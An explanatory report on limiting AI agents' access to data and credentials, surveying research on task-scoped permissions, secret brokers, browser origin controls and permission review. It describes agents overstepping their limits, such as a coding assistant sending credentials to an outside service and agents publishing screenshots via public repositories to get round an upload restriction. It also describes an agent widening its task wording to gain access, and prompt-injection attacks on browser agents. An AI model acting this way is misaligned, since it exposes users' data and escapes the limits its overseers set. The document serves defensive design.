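A 1Password survey of 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms, conducted in May and June 2026, suggests that long-lived access is common. 1Password sells credential management software and is developing a product for this problem. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*, 40% of developers gave agents persistent access to systems and secrets. At about four in ten organisations, agents could reach data nobody had approved for them. The figures are self-reported, and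 1Password did not inspect the permissions.

### The confused deputy

A standing account can also give people access they do not have themselves. Suppose a temporary worker in marketing may not read disability notes, but the renewal agent's account may. The worker asks the agent which customers would find it hard to switch providers. The agent reads the notes and answers, and the database allows this because the agent's account has permission to read them.

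This is the confused deputy problem, which is older than language models. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an Android example in which an app without permission to read the phone's location gets it from the settings app, which has that permission. Surapani and colleagues describe a remedy in which the database checks both the agent's authority and the user's. This works only if the agent, the login system and the database all identify the person behind the request in the same way.

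The problem becomes harder when agents hand work to one another. In an example from Surapani and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise invoices in an inbox, and one email contains instructions to make a payment. The agent passes the instructions to a finance agent without mentioning that the user authorised only reading. The finance agent has a valid payment credential, so the payment service makes the payment.

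The same gap can exist without a malicious email. Suppose the renewal agent's token excludes the support system, but the company's support agent can read that system. The renewal agent asks which of its 50 customers sounded angry last month, and the support agent reads the transcripts and replies. The renewal agent now has information from a system that its own token still excludes.

To prevent this, an agent that delegates work should pass on no more access than it has, and preferably less. The support agent should handle the request with no more access than the renewal agent had, so it could not open the transcripts. If the renewal agent asks another agent to check plan prices, that agent should receive access to the prices but not to the whole customer table.

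OAuth only partly supports this. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes token exchange, an extension that can represent one program acting on behalf of another. But *AIP* (2026) argues that the new token does not record the original chain of approvals, and that an agent cannot narrow a token it already holds. Only the authorization server can do that, when it issues the token. In an example from *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a coding agent asks a ticketing agent to do something for a developer, which would require several nested tokens.

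Macaroons are a different kind of token. An agent holding one can add restrictions before passing it to a second agent, which then cannot do more than the first agent's token allowed. Surapani and colleagues suggest restrictions such as a task identifier, a time limit or a maximum number of uses, all of which the receiving server must be able to interpret. Adding restrictions is optional, however, and an agent scored on renewals gains nothing by limiting the second agent. The program that runs the agents should therefore add them instead of leaving the choice to the model.

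The Model Context Protocol forbids servers to accept tokens issued for other services or to forward a client's token to another service. If a server forwarded a token, the second service might treat the agent's request as coming from that server, and its log could name the wrong caller. Forwarding is a practical concern because 81 of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested connected to another service on the user's behalf.

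Research on the confused deputy usually assumes an attacker. Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any agent action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, which covers the renewal agent reading payment histories. But they assume that agents exceed this minimum only when an outsider prompts them. Their defence, SEAgent, blocked every attack in their tests, but the tests do not measure how well it restrains an agent that overreaches to improve its own score.

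### Keeping keys out of the agent's workspace

A narrow token helps little if broader ones are stored beside it. The network security company NordLayer has described two cases its monitoring product uncovered. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports that in the first, an engineer asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a configuration file containing an access token for GitLab, where the engineer's company kept its code. The file also held production passwords, a token for the human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service.

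The assistant read the entire file in ten sessions over three weeks, each time sending the contents to an outside AI service. When it later worked in a fresh copy of the project without that file, it listed all the computer's environment variables (settings that programs can read) and exposed more passwords. It then admitted the leak and recommended replacing the credentials. There is no sign that an attack or a score was involved. The assistant had a legitimate reason to open the file, but the file contained far more than the one token it needed.

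Keys also end up in files that developers may not expect to contain secrets. When a developer tells Claude Code to stop asking before it runs a particular command, the agent saves the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files.

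A secret broker keeps the real key outside the agent's workspace. In Anthropic's version, the agent has only a placeholder, which it puts into requests as it would a real key. A program outside the workspace checks each request's destination against a list of approved addresses. If the destination is on the list, the program replaces the placeholder with the real key and sends the request on. Otherwise, the request goes out with the useless placeholder. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a similar proxy that runs on the user's computer and adds the key to requests leaving an agent's sandbox. By default, a key is available to all sandboxes, but a user can restrict it to one.

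In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their employer, Corvic AI. They ran a fixed set of 16 checks from inside a sandbox. They searched its environment variables and common file locations for keys, and sent requests to outside services that return whatever they receive. None of the checks exposed a key, and an approved request to GitHub succeeded. They did not test an agent that was actively trying to get around the broker.

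The researchers also used their own judgement to score eight threats, on a scale up to 25, before and after adding the broker. The threat from a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4. The threat from a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15, because hiding a key does not narrow its scope. If the renewal agent requests a full customer record through a broker, the broker attaches the key and the database returns all 12 fields.

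Brokers can also block legitimate work. One of the two connections that Kenney and colleagues tested failed because the broker put the key in the request header, while the service expected it in the web address. Anthropic's placeholders do not work with programs that use the key to compute a signature, and some programs reject a placeholder because it doesn't look like a valid key. Some credentials are also still exposed, because if a program uses its hidden key to obtain a temporary token, that token arrives in the workspace unmasked.

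A broker could restrict the request itself as well as the destination. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) describes a prototype that gives the agent a narrowly defined action instead of a key. For the renewal task, that action could be to fetch four named fields for one of 50 customer numbers. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) combines keys held in hardware with limited mandates that a person signs. Both designs could reduce overreach, but only if someone defines the action or mandate narrowly enough.

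### A second route to the same data

In NordLayer's second case, an employee wanted an AI assistant to retrieve pages from Confluence, the company's documentation system. The official Model Context Protocol connection appeared to block those pages. The employee asked whether a new API token, a key for calling Confluence directly, would work instead. The assistant confirmed that it did.

The company had restricted one connection to the pages, but they remained available through another, so a narrower scope on the official connection would have made no difference. To close the second route, the company would have had to stop employees from creating such tokens for agents, or have Confluence apply the same page restrictions to every agent credential. TechRadar quotes NordLayer's Vakaris Noreika as saying that controls cover only the cases someone anticipated.

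Agents also find such routes without a suggestion from the user. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) describes agents that needed to show screenshots to code reviewers. GitHub allowed these image uploads only through a browser, and the agents worked from a command line. Some created public repositories and put the images there, and one published a utility company's billing records this way. Of the exposed images, 93% were in repositories that employees had created under their own usernames. These agents were disclosing data they already had, but they too got around an obstacle by using other access available to them.

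The renewal agent has a second route to support transcripts. Its token excludes the separate store that holds them, so the store's server will refuse every request from the agent. But each customer record also contains transcripts of that customer's support conversations, and the agent can read those with its token for the customer table.

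## Permissions worked out for each task

The renewal agent can reach the transcripts because someone approved access to customer records in general, without knowing which job the agent would use them for. A narrower approach is to have a program read the task description before the agent starts and grant only the access it predicts the task will need.

Details vary between systems, but a typical run has these steps:

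1. The manager submits the task as text, such as "email a renewal offer at list price to these 50 customers".
2. A separate program reads the text along with a list of possible permissions or the documentation for the agent's tools. It returns the permissions the task appears to need, which here are reading the customer database and sending external email.
3. The system removes any permission that the manager's role does not allow.
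4. It issues credentials for the remaining permissions, or checks each tool call against them.
5. The agent does the work, and its permissions end with the task.

Companies usually give employees access by role, because reviewing each person's access before every task would take too long. Noyan (2026) argues in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* that reviewing each task is practical for agents, because their tasks arrive as text and a program can decide on access in a fraction of a second.

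### Why the agent should not choose its own permissions

An agent scored on renewals has a reason to ask for more access than the task needs, and once it starts reading, its context may contain planted instructions. For both reasons, a separate program should decide what access the agent gets.

Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system from Google in which one language model writes a policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it on every tool call. The policy-writing model starts with only the user's request and the tool documentation. They acknowledge that using one language model to restrict another may seem circular, but argue that the policy-writing model does a single, well-defined translation without seeing untrusted data, while the agent takes many steps and can drift from its goal.

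Noyan makes a simpler point, that an agent cannot misuse a credential it never received, however well it reasons. This applies equally to a hijacked agent and to one pursuing its score. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), most research on agents likewise enforces least privilege outside the model.

A separate program can still predict the wrong permissions for a task. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark in which leading models had to infer permissions before a task began. The models withheld some necessary access and granted some unnecessary access.

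### Measuring over-grants and under-grants

Noyan measured both errors on 600 work requests from six departments of a fictional company, TechCorp. A language model generated the requests and labelled each with the minimum permissions it needed, from a list of 15. Independent expert labels agreed with these almost perfectly (0.967 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and has a maximum of 1). Noyan used 500 requests for training and 100 for testing.

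The over-grant rate is the share of tasks that receive at least one permission they do not need. The under-grant rate is the share that are missing at least one permission they need. These rates count all permissions equally, so Noyan also weighted each permission by risk. Four high-risk permissions have a weight of 3, eight have a weight of 2, and three have a weight of 1, for a total of 31.

Let G be the set of permissions granted, N the set needed and w(p) the weight of permission p. Then, for one task:

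Weighted over-grant = sum of w(p) over permissions in G but not in N

Exposure removed = (sum of w(p) over permissions not in G) ÷ 31

Suppose a task needs one permission of weight 2, and the system grants it along with an unneeded permission of weight 3. The weighted over-grant is 3, and the system has removed 26 of the 31 units of exposure, or 84%. Withholding both permissions would remove 100% of the exposure but make the task impossible. The percentage of exposure removed therefore means little without the under-grant rate.

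Noyan compared three ways to predict permissions from the task text. The first was a simple statistical model based on word frequencies. The second was Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose language model, given six worked examples in its prompt. The third was RoBERTa-large, a much smaller language model that Noyan trained on the 500 requests.

| Classifier | Over-grant rate | Under-grant rate | Average weighted over-grant |
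|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 1.12 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.63 |

Haiku broke fewer tasks, but RoBERTa left less unneeded access. Noyan preferred RoBERTa as a security gate, arguing that granting too little access delays work but gives an attacker nothing.

Both models return a confidence for each permission, so an operator can require more confidence before granting the riskier ones. Noyan tried six settings. Before the experiments, Noyan had committed to a deployment standard of an under-grant rate below 10% and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed) of at least 0.90. No setting met both conditions. At its strictest setting, RoBERTa reached a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks lost a permission they needed. At its loosest, the under-grant rate was still 16%. Haiku's lowest under-grant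 rate was 10%, with a precision of only 0.697.

With 100 test tasks, a measured under-grant rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 14% to 30%, so RoBERTa's shortfall at its recommended setting is unlikely to be due to chance. If a system enforced these permissions, about a fifth of tasks would fail or need someone to approve more access.

### What each layer removed

Noyan's full design grants a permission only if the department's role allows it, the classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no rule prohibits the combination. The table compares these layers with giving every agent all 15 permissions. The classifier is RoBERTa at its recommended setting.

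| Layers in use | Weighted exposure removed | Under-grant rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role ceiling, classifier and prohibited combinations | 84.4% | 23% |

The large gap between the first two rows is the main evidence for deriving permissions from tasks. Few companies give an agent every permission, so the role ceiling is a more realistic starting point. The classifier still removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained under the role ceiling.

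Most of the remaining access was needed for the tasks. The classifier granted permissions worth about 4.9 units per task, of which only 0.53 units were unneeded. A perfect classifier would therefore have removed at most about 86%. The role ceiling's additional 0.2 points came entirely from two tasks in which it removed a permission the task needed, so it slightly improved the measure but made the system worse.

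The prohibited combinations target a pattern that Simon Willison, a programmer, named the lethal trifecta, in which an agent has private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Noyan wrote three rules:

- If a task can read the database, it may not make web requests, except in Data and Analytics.
- If a task can read the database, it may not send external email, except in four departments whose work requires it.
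- If a task can read uploaded files, it may not make web requests.

These rules never fired on the RoBERTa classifier's output, because the classifier never granted a prohibited pair. Without the departmental exceptions, the rules fired on seven test tasks, and in six of those they removed a permission the classifier had correctly granted.

Noyan then removed the classifier to see whether the rules would help if it failed. The rules reduced the role ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks, because the ceiling often contained both permissions in a prohibited pair when the task needed only one. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both. Noyan therefore recommends applying the rules when the agent tries to use the second permission in a pair, but did not test that version.

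The design has not yet been tested on a real company's work, and one author ran the whole evaluation. The training and test requests came from the same six departments, so the classifier may partly have learned each department's habits. All the requests were legitimate, so the evaluation does not show how the classifier would respond to a task description written to obtain extra access.

### Why database access dominates the remaining risk

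The permission `database_read` accounted for 25% of RoBERTa's over-grants at the recommended setting. Its share of the weighted total was higher, at 34%, because it has a weight of 3, while the average over-granted permission weighed about 2.2.

Noyan attributes this to the list of permissions more than to the classifier. A single permission covers both harmless lookups and highly sensitive queries, so even a better classifier could not separate them. Noyan proposes splitting that permission into versions for low- and high-sensitivity data. The classifier could then choose between them, but Noyan has not yet measured how well it would do so.

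The renewal campaign shows a larger problem with the label. The task needs data from the customer database, so `database_read` is correctly granted and does not count as an over-grant. But like the `customers:read` scope, it opens every field for every customer. Noyan's figures therefore measure whether an agent can open a system it does not need, but not whether it reads unneeded data in a system it does need.

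### Deciding which websites a browser agent may read

For an agent that works in a web browser, a permission can be a website. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes Google's design, called Agent Origin Sets. An origin is roughly a single website, and the design sorts origins into two lists for each task:

- From read-only origins, the acting model may take in content.
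- On read-writable origins, it may also click and type.

Suppose a user asks the agent to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a supermarket cart. The agent needs only read access to the recipe site, but it needs both read and write access to the supermarket site. If the recipe page contains an advertisement from a third site, the browser hides the advertisement from the model.

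The acting model proposes the sites, and a separate gating function decides whether each is relevant to the task. The gating function receives no untrusted page content, so a malicious page cannot directly influence it to add a site. A similar check runs before the agent can visit a new site partway through the task. Chrome also prompts the user before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical information.

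This design limits reading directly, whatever the agent's motive. But Google's first release was simpler and tracked only the read-writable list. Parker explains that it is hard to find the right balance before seeing how the restrictions affect users' tasks.

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested seven browsers with built-in agents in late January and early February 2026. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's content, even when both appear on the same page. The tests showed that an agent that can read the whole page can carry information across that boundary.

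In one attack, a malicious page embeds a page from another site that holds the user's private data. When the user asks for a summary, the agent follows hidden instructions to include the embedded page and type the result into a form, which automatically sends it to the attacker. The attack works only if the site holding the private data allows other sites to embed it.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the full attack on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet also met the preconditions, so their resistance to prompt injection was the only remaining defense. Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger protection at the time, but their agents could do less. The most restrictive browsers gave the model only limited information about a page, in a fixed format.

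Even with both lists in place, controlling access by origin is coarse for the renewal campaign. If the company's customer system runs on one website, the gating function has to allow that site, and the agent can then read every customer page there that the manager's login can open.

### Narrowing tools, arguments and packaged skills

Four other designs narrow access at different points, and they start from different information.

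| Design | What it takes as input | What it narrows |
|---|---|---|
| PAuth | The user's signed task text and descriptions of the tools | Each tool call, down to its exact arguments |
| AgenTRIM | The agent's code and test runs, then its proposed calls and progress | The tools available at each step |
| Conseca | The task, tool documentation and context that the developer trusts | Which tools the agent may call, and with which arguments |
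| SkillScope | A packaged skill and user tasks generated from it | Actions inside the skill that a task does not authorise or need |

Sharma and colleagues propose PAuth as a remedy for broad OAuth scopes. The user signs the task text, and each server involved independently works out which calls the task implies. If the task is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance and the card company reports $1,200, the bank accepts a payment of $300 but asks the user about a payment of $301. The card company signs the balance it reports, so the agent cannot substitute another figure.

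This gives a server the manager's instruction, which an ordinary data server never receives. Every participating server therefore learns what the user is trying to do. In tests on 100 fully specified tasks, PAuth allowed all the necessary calls without asking the user, and it stopped all 634 calls that departed from the tasks. Working out the permitted calls cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in model use, and each server must pay its own share.

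For the renewal campaign, PAuth could limit the agent to looking up the 50 customers. But it checks a call's arguments, not the content of the reply, so if the lookup tool returns whole records, the agent still receives all 12 fields.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) presents Conseca, a system developed at Google in which a language model writes a policy for each task and ordinary code enforces it. In one example, the task is to find unread work emails and answer the urgent ones. The policy allows the agent to send mail only from the user's account, only to work addresses, and only with "urgent" in the subject line. It prohibits deleting mail.

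The agent completed an average of 12.0 out of 20 office tasks with Conseca, 14.0 without restrictions, and 12.2 under a fixed policy that prohibited only deletion. It completed none under a fixed policy that prohibited every change. Conseca prevented the agent from completing some tasks by blocking steps that it relied on but that were not strictly necessary, such as creating an empty file before writing to it.

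Sapien builds on Conseca by letting a policy depend on what the agent has already done. A policy can require an agent to read an invoice before paying it and then restrict the payment to the invoiced amount. On 97 short tasks, agents using Sapien completed between one and five fewer than unrestricted agents, depending on the model. Some failures arose because the model that wrote the policy had not seen the data. In one, the policy required the hotel name from the user's request, "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed it as "London Luxury".

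*SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines skills, which are packages of instructions and code that users install to extend an agent. The paper gives the example of a skill that charts a user's work sessions but also sends the chart to an outside Telegram account and collects the computer's command history. SkillScope generates tasks that a user might give the skill, removes a suspicious action, and treats the action as unnecessary if the skill still completes each task.

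Wu and colleagues found unneeded or unauthorised actions in 6,590 of 68,312 public skills, or nearly 10%. SkillScope then rewrote skills so that such actions run only when the task calls for them. These actions then ran 88.56% less often, and the skills still completed every legitimate task in the test.

### Why task permissions often leave reading open

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's tools into low- and high-risk groups, and by default treats tools that only read as low-risk. When the agent proposes only low-risk calls, all the low-risk tools remain available, and a second model reviews only high-risk calls. With these defaults, AgenTRIM could stop the renewal agent from sending an unjustified email but would not stop the agent from reading support transcripts. A company could classify the transcript tool as high-risk, but this would add checks to a system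 that already takes about 1.85 times as long as an unrestricted agent.

Sapien can restrict reads, but one of its own examples does not. The task is to forward an invoice from a company called Acme. The policy lets the agent search the inbox for anything and applies a check later, when the agent tries to forward a message. Tiffany and colleagues leave the search open because an agent might reasonably look for "Acme" or for "invoice". The check stops the agent from forwarding the wrong email, but the agent can still learn from the rest of the inbox.

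The way researchers score these defences also makes unneeded reading look minor. In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) test a defence by offering it calls that a task does not need and recording which ones it would allow. Their leakage score is the total weight of the calls it would allow, divided by the total weight of all the calls offered. A reversible read of the user's own data has a weight of 1, and an irreversible payment to someone else 27.

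Those weights make sense if the main danger is an attacker who wants to move money. They understate the risk from an agent that reads sensitive data to improve its score, because one payment counts as much as 27 such reads. Noyan puts database reading in the highest risk tier, so the same read can be among the most or the least serious actions, depending on the measure.

*Ajar* is still useful for its broader finding that a defence's record against attacks and its task completion rate do not show how much access it leaves open. Two of the five defences tested had almost identical leakage scores, but their task completion rates differed by 37 percentage points.

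### When the task is to raise the number

All these designs depend on the task statement. Consider two ways a manager could describe the renewal campaign:

- "Email a renewal offer at list price to these 50 customers."
- "Raise renewals among these 50 customers."

The first needs four fields. The second gives the agent a reason to read the payment failures, the transcripts and even the disability note. When the task is to improve the score, any read that improves it serves the task, and a system that permits that read has interpreted the request correctly.

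The result of SkillScope's test depends on how the task is defined. Suppose an installed skill reads payment histories before it writes the offers. If the task is to send 50 offers, the agent can still complete it without that step, so the read was unnecessary. If the task is to raise renewals, removing the step could lower the renewal rate, so the same read looks necessary.

Tiffany and colleagues state that Sapien will write a broad policy for a vague request and may therefore allow harmful calls. The wording of the request also mattered in Conseca's test, in which a planted email asked the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Conseca blocked the forwarding when the user had asked for something narrower, such as sorting mail, but allowed it when the user had asked the agent to carry out whatever the urgent emails requested.

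PAuth asks the user about vague requests. Sharma and colleagues assume that a task is unambiguous, but they also tested the original wording of their 100 tasks. In 29 of them, the wording was too vague or referred to information elsewhere, so PAuth asked for approval. That is safer than silently granting access, provided the user can judge the request. But a manager who wants more renewals may well approve the agent's request to see payment histories.

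The agent can also influence how the task is worded. To avoid such interruptions, PAuth lets the agent propose a more specific version, which the user then reviews and signs. An agent pursuing a score could propose "review each customer's payment history and send the most suitable offer". This is specific enough for a server to enforce, but it would authorise the reading that the narrower task would have excluded.

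A manager can avoid this by describing the work instead of the target. Earlier experiments found that stating limits in a prompt can make an agent less likely to overstep. The wording matters more here because a separate program turns it into permissions that the agent cannot ignore. However, the manager has to decide in advance how the agent should pursue renewals, and the agent may need more access partway through.

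If the company wants to let the agent choose its method, the limits have to come from something other than the task. Noyan's role ceilings and prohibited combinations are such limits, but all three prohibitions block sending without restricting what the agent can read. The rule against combining database access with external email also exempts Customer Success, the department that sends renewal proposals.

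The company could instead prohibit all renewal tasks from opening disability notes, however the manager words the request. It would then need a permission that separates the notes from the rest of the customer record, which neither `customers:read` nor `database_read` does.

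## When a task turns out to need more access

Noyan's classifier left about a fifth of tasks without a permission they needed. A company cannot let all those tasks fail, so it needs a way to give an agent more access partway through a task. If the thirty-first customer is on a withdrawn plan, the renewal agent should be able to request the catalogue of current plans. But it can use the same procedure to request payment histories, which would help its score, so whoever handles the requests has to tell the two kinds apart.

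### Choosing between a weak tool and a strong one

Many agents take more access than they need even when no score rewards it. Yang, Bu and colleagues measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) using ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks in eight domains such as databases, healthcare and business. Each task comes with six tools that can each complete it, three with low privilege and three with more than the task requires. If a user asks about their calendar, for example, one tool might read only the calendar while another also opens email and files.

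The agent has up to five turns. The lower-privilege tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. Yang and colleagues count a run as over-privileged if the agent uses a higher-privilege tool while a lower-privilege one remains untried. They also record whether the agent chose the higher-privilege tool first or turned to it after a failure.

Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, but under 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 used strong tools much more often after weak ones failed. It chose a strong tool first in only five scenarios, but turned to one in 13 scenarios after one weak tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

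The 99 scenarios in which the strong tools expose more data than the task needs are the closest match to data overreach. Qwen3-8B used a strong tool too early in 54.5% of these, DeepSeek-v3.2 in 38.4% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.0%. The agents gained nothing from the extra data, so these rates do not show what the same models would do if extra data raised their score.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. When Yang and colleagues applied one such method to Qwen2.5-7B, its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. An instruction to prefer the least powerful tool reduced over-privileged use, but it worked less well once tools began to fail.

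Training aimed directly at privilege worked better. Yang and colleagues first trained models on worked examples that compared the tools' permissions. They then rewarded the models for finishing simulated tasks with weak tools, and penalised them most for using a strong tool without trying a weak one. Qwen3-8B's rate fell to 27.0%, and two smaller Qwen3 models ended at 39.7% and 18.9%. The models' scores on general knowledge and mathematics fell by less than two points. The training tasks had the same design as the test, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

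### Showing the agent how powerful each tool is

In October 2026, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* tested a simpler remedy on eight models. The researchers added a note to every tool description in ToolPrivBench, giving the tool's privilege class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. Nothing enforced these costs. As a control, they tried notes in the same format that gave each tool's typical response time instead.

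The privilege notes reduced over-privileged selection by up to 19.3 percentage points. The response-time notes did not reduce it on any model, and on DeepSeek-v3.2 they raised it by 12.1 points. The improvement therefore came from the information about privilege rather than the extra text.

On most models, though, the notes mainly delayed the use of a strong tool. The benchmark stops counting a strong tool as over-privileged once the agent has tried all three weak ones, although each weak tool would have worked on a second attempt. The results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most, show the difference:

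| What the agent received | Used a strong tool while a weak one was untried | Used a strong tool at any point | Finished without a strong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Privilege notes | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| An instruction to use least privilege | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The agent had an instruction to retry at the same privilege level before moving up, and notes showing which tools were at that level. It still used a strong tool in 39.3% of scenarios.

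Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the opposite problem. It over-selected in only 1.5% of scenarios without any help, but it completed just 19.9% of them. It usually tried each weak tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. This is safe, but someone then has to tell the agent to try again.

An agent can ignore a label, and neither study tested labels on an agent that would gain by doing so. If the renewal agent sees that payment histories have a privilege cost of 8 out of 10, reading them still raises its expected score, because the score includes no penalty for privilege cost.

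### Making the agent pay for access

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose a cost that the agent cannot ignore. The agent starts with little access and pays from a limited budget for as long as it holds more. A separate program, the issuer, grants the credentials and keeps the accounts:

1. The agent's owner sets a baseline, which the agent holds for free, and an envelope, which is the most it may hold without a change of policy. The organisation's security staff set a ceiling, a list of combinations that no agent may hold.
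2. Before choosing a tool, the agent sees how much per minute the necessary access would cost.
3. The agent requests access. The issuer refuses anything outside the envelope or above the ceiling.
4. If the budget can cover the cost for a minimum period, the issuer grants a temporary lease without asking anyone. Otherwise, the owner decides.
5. The agent pays until the lease expires or it gives the access back. If the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws everything above the baseline.
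6. If the agent leases the same access in task after task, an audit proposes adding it to the baseline, and the owner decides.

The cost depends on everything the agent has leased:

Cost per minute = s × (sum of h × w over all current leases)

The weight w reflects the power of the operation, and the paper's suggested values are 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests, including refused ones. The multiplier s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The paper's example is a version of the lethal trifecta: untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something outside. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of these and 3 with two, and the issuer always refuses the third. A lease still counts towards the combination after it ends, because the agent's context may still contain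 what it read.

The renewal agent can already send email, so leasing access to payment histories would give it two of the three. A first lease would use 3 × 1 × 1 = 3 units per minute. The example budget holds 600 units and refills at 5 units per minute, so the agent could read the histories without running out, and the issuer would never consult the owner. However, the issuer would refuse access to the support transcripts because customers write them, so they count as untrusted input as well as sensitive data.

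Parkinson and colleagues chose their numbers for illustration, so a company could set stricter ones. But the formula suits write access better than read access. The weight reflects what an operation can change, so reading a disability note has the same weight as reading a price list. The formula also counts minutes of access, although an agent can read 50 payment histories in seconds. Parkinson and colleagues recognise that a disclosure can happen that quickly, and they recommend using the ceiling, or approval for each use, where nobody could undo the harm.

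The full design is still a proposal. The experiment with privilege notes, by an overlapping team, tested visible costs without a budget behind them.

### How carefully people review requests

Elastic least privilege still relies on a person to handle requests that exceed its budget, and many agents ask for approval far more often. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, but the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests that they examine plans more closely than single commands.

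Anthropic also tested reviewers directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects. Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the classifier the default.

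Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this loss of attention approval fatigue. Fatigue also leads people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision.

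*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) includes a request much like the one for payment histories. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's requests. In one of those seven, the agent wanted to read recent bank transactions to help with a trip budget. Of the 34 participants who reviewed every action, 12 (35%) approved it.

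Another group first chose a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. For private information, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask", and 15 of those 23 (65%) then approved the request for bank transactions. The two percentages are not strictly comparable, because people who chose "never" did not see the request. Only ten people chose "never", although it would have blocked all the unnecessary reading of private data without stopping any required action. An "ask" rule delays the decision until the agent makes a specific request, which may sound reasonable.

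### Which requests are worth showing

Showing a reviewer every request can be less safe than showing only some of them. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews and becomes less reliable with each one after that. When the reviewer saw all 125 coding-agent actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. That fell to 42% when an automated filter passed on only the riskiest 64% of actions. Turan assumed the rate of fatigue instead of measuring it in people, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the simulation shows how fatigue could help the renewal agent's request for payment histories get approved if it came after dozens of harmless ones, even if the agent never meant to tire anyone out.

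Predicting a person's answer is one way to reduce the number of permission prompts. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the choices of 205 people to build a model that predicts whether a person will share a given piece of data. The model was right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time for high-confidence predictions. This approach makes sense when people decide about their own data. In the renewal campaign, however, the manager decides about customers' data, and a model trained on the manager's past approvals could learn to approve whatever raises renewals.

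Another option is to have a second model review requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes OpenAI's version for Codex. OpenAI keeps the reviewer separate because an agent trained to complete tasks may treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 720 needed access outside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven, and only three of the denials led the agent to stop and ask the user.

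In tests with synthetic examples, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers. But the reviewer does not see actions inside the sandbox, so if the renewal agent could already reach the payment histories from there, it would not need to request access. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that a model hiding its intent could write a request that looks harmless.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that users often had to choose between frequent permission prompts and automated reviewers they could barely inspect or control.

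### A request "to personalise offers"

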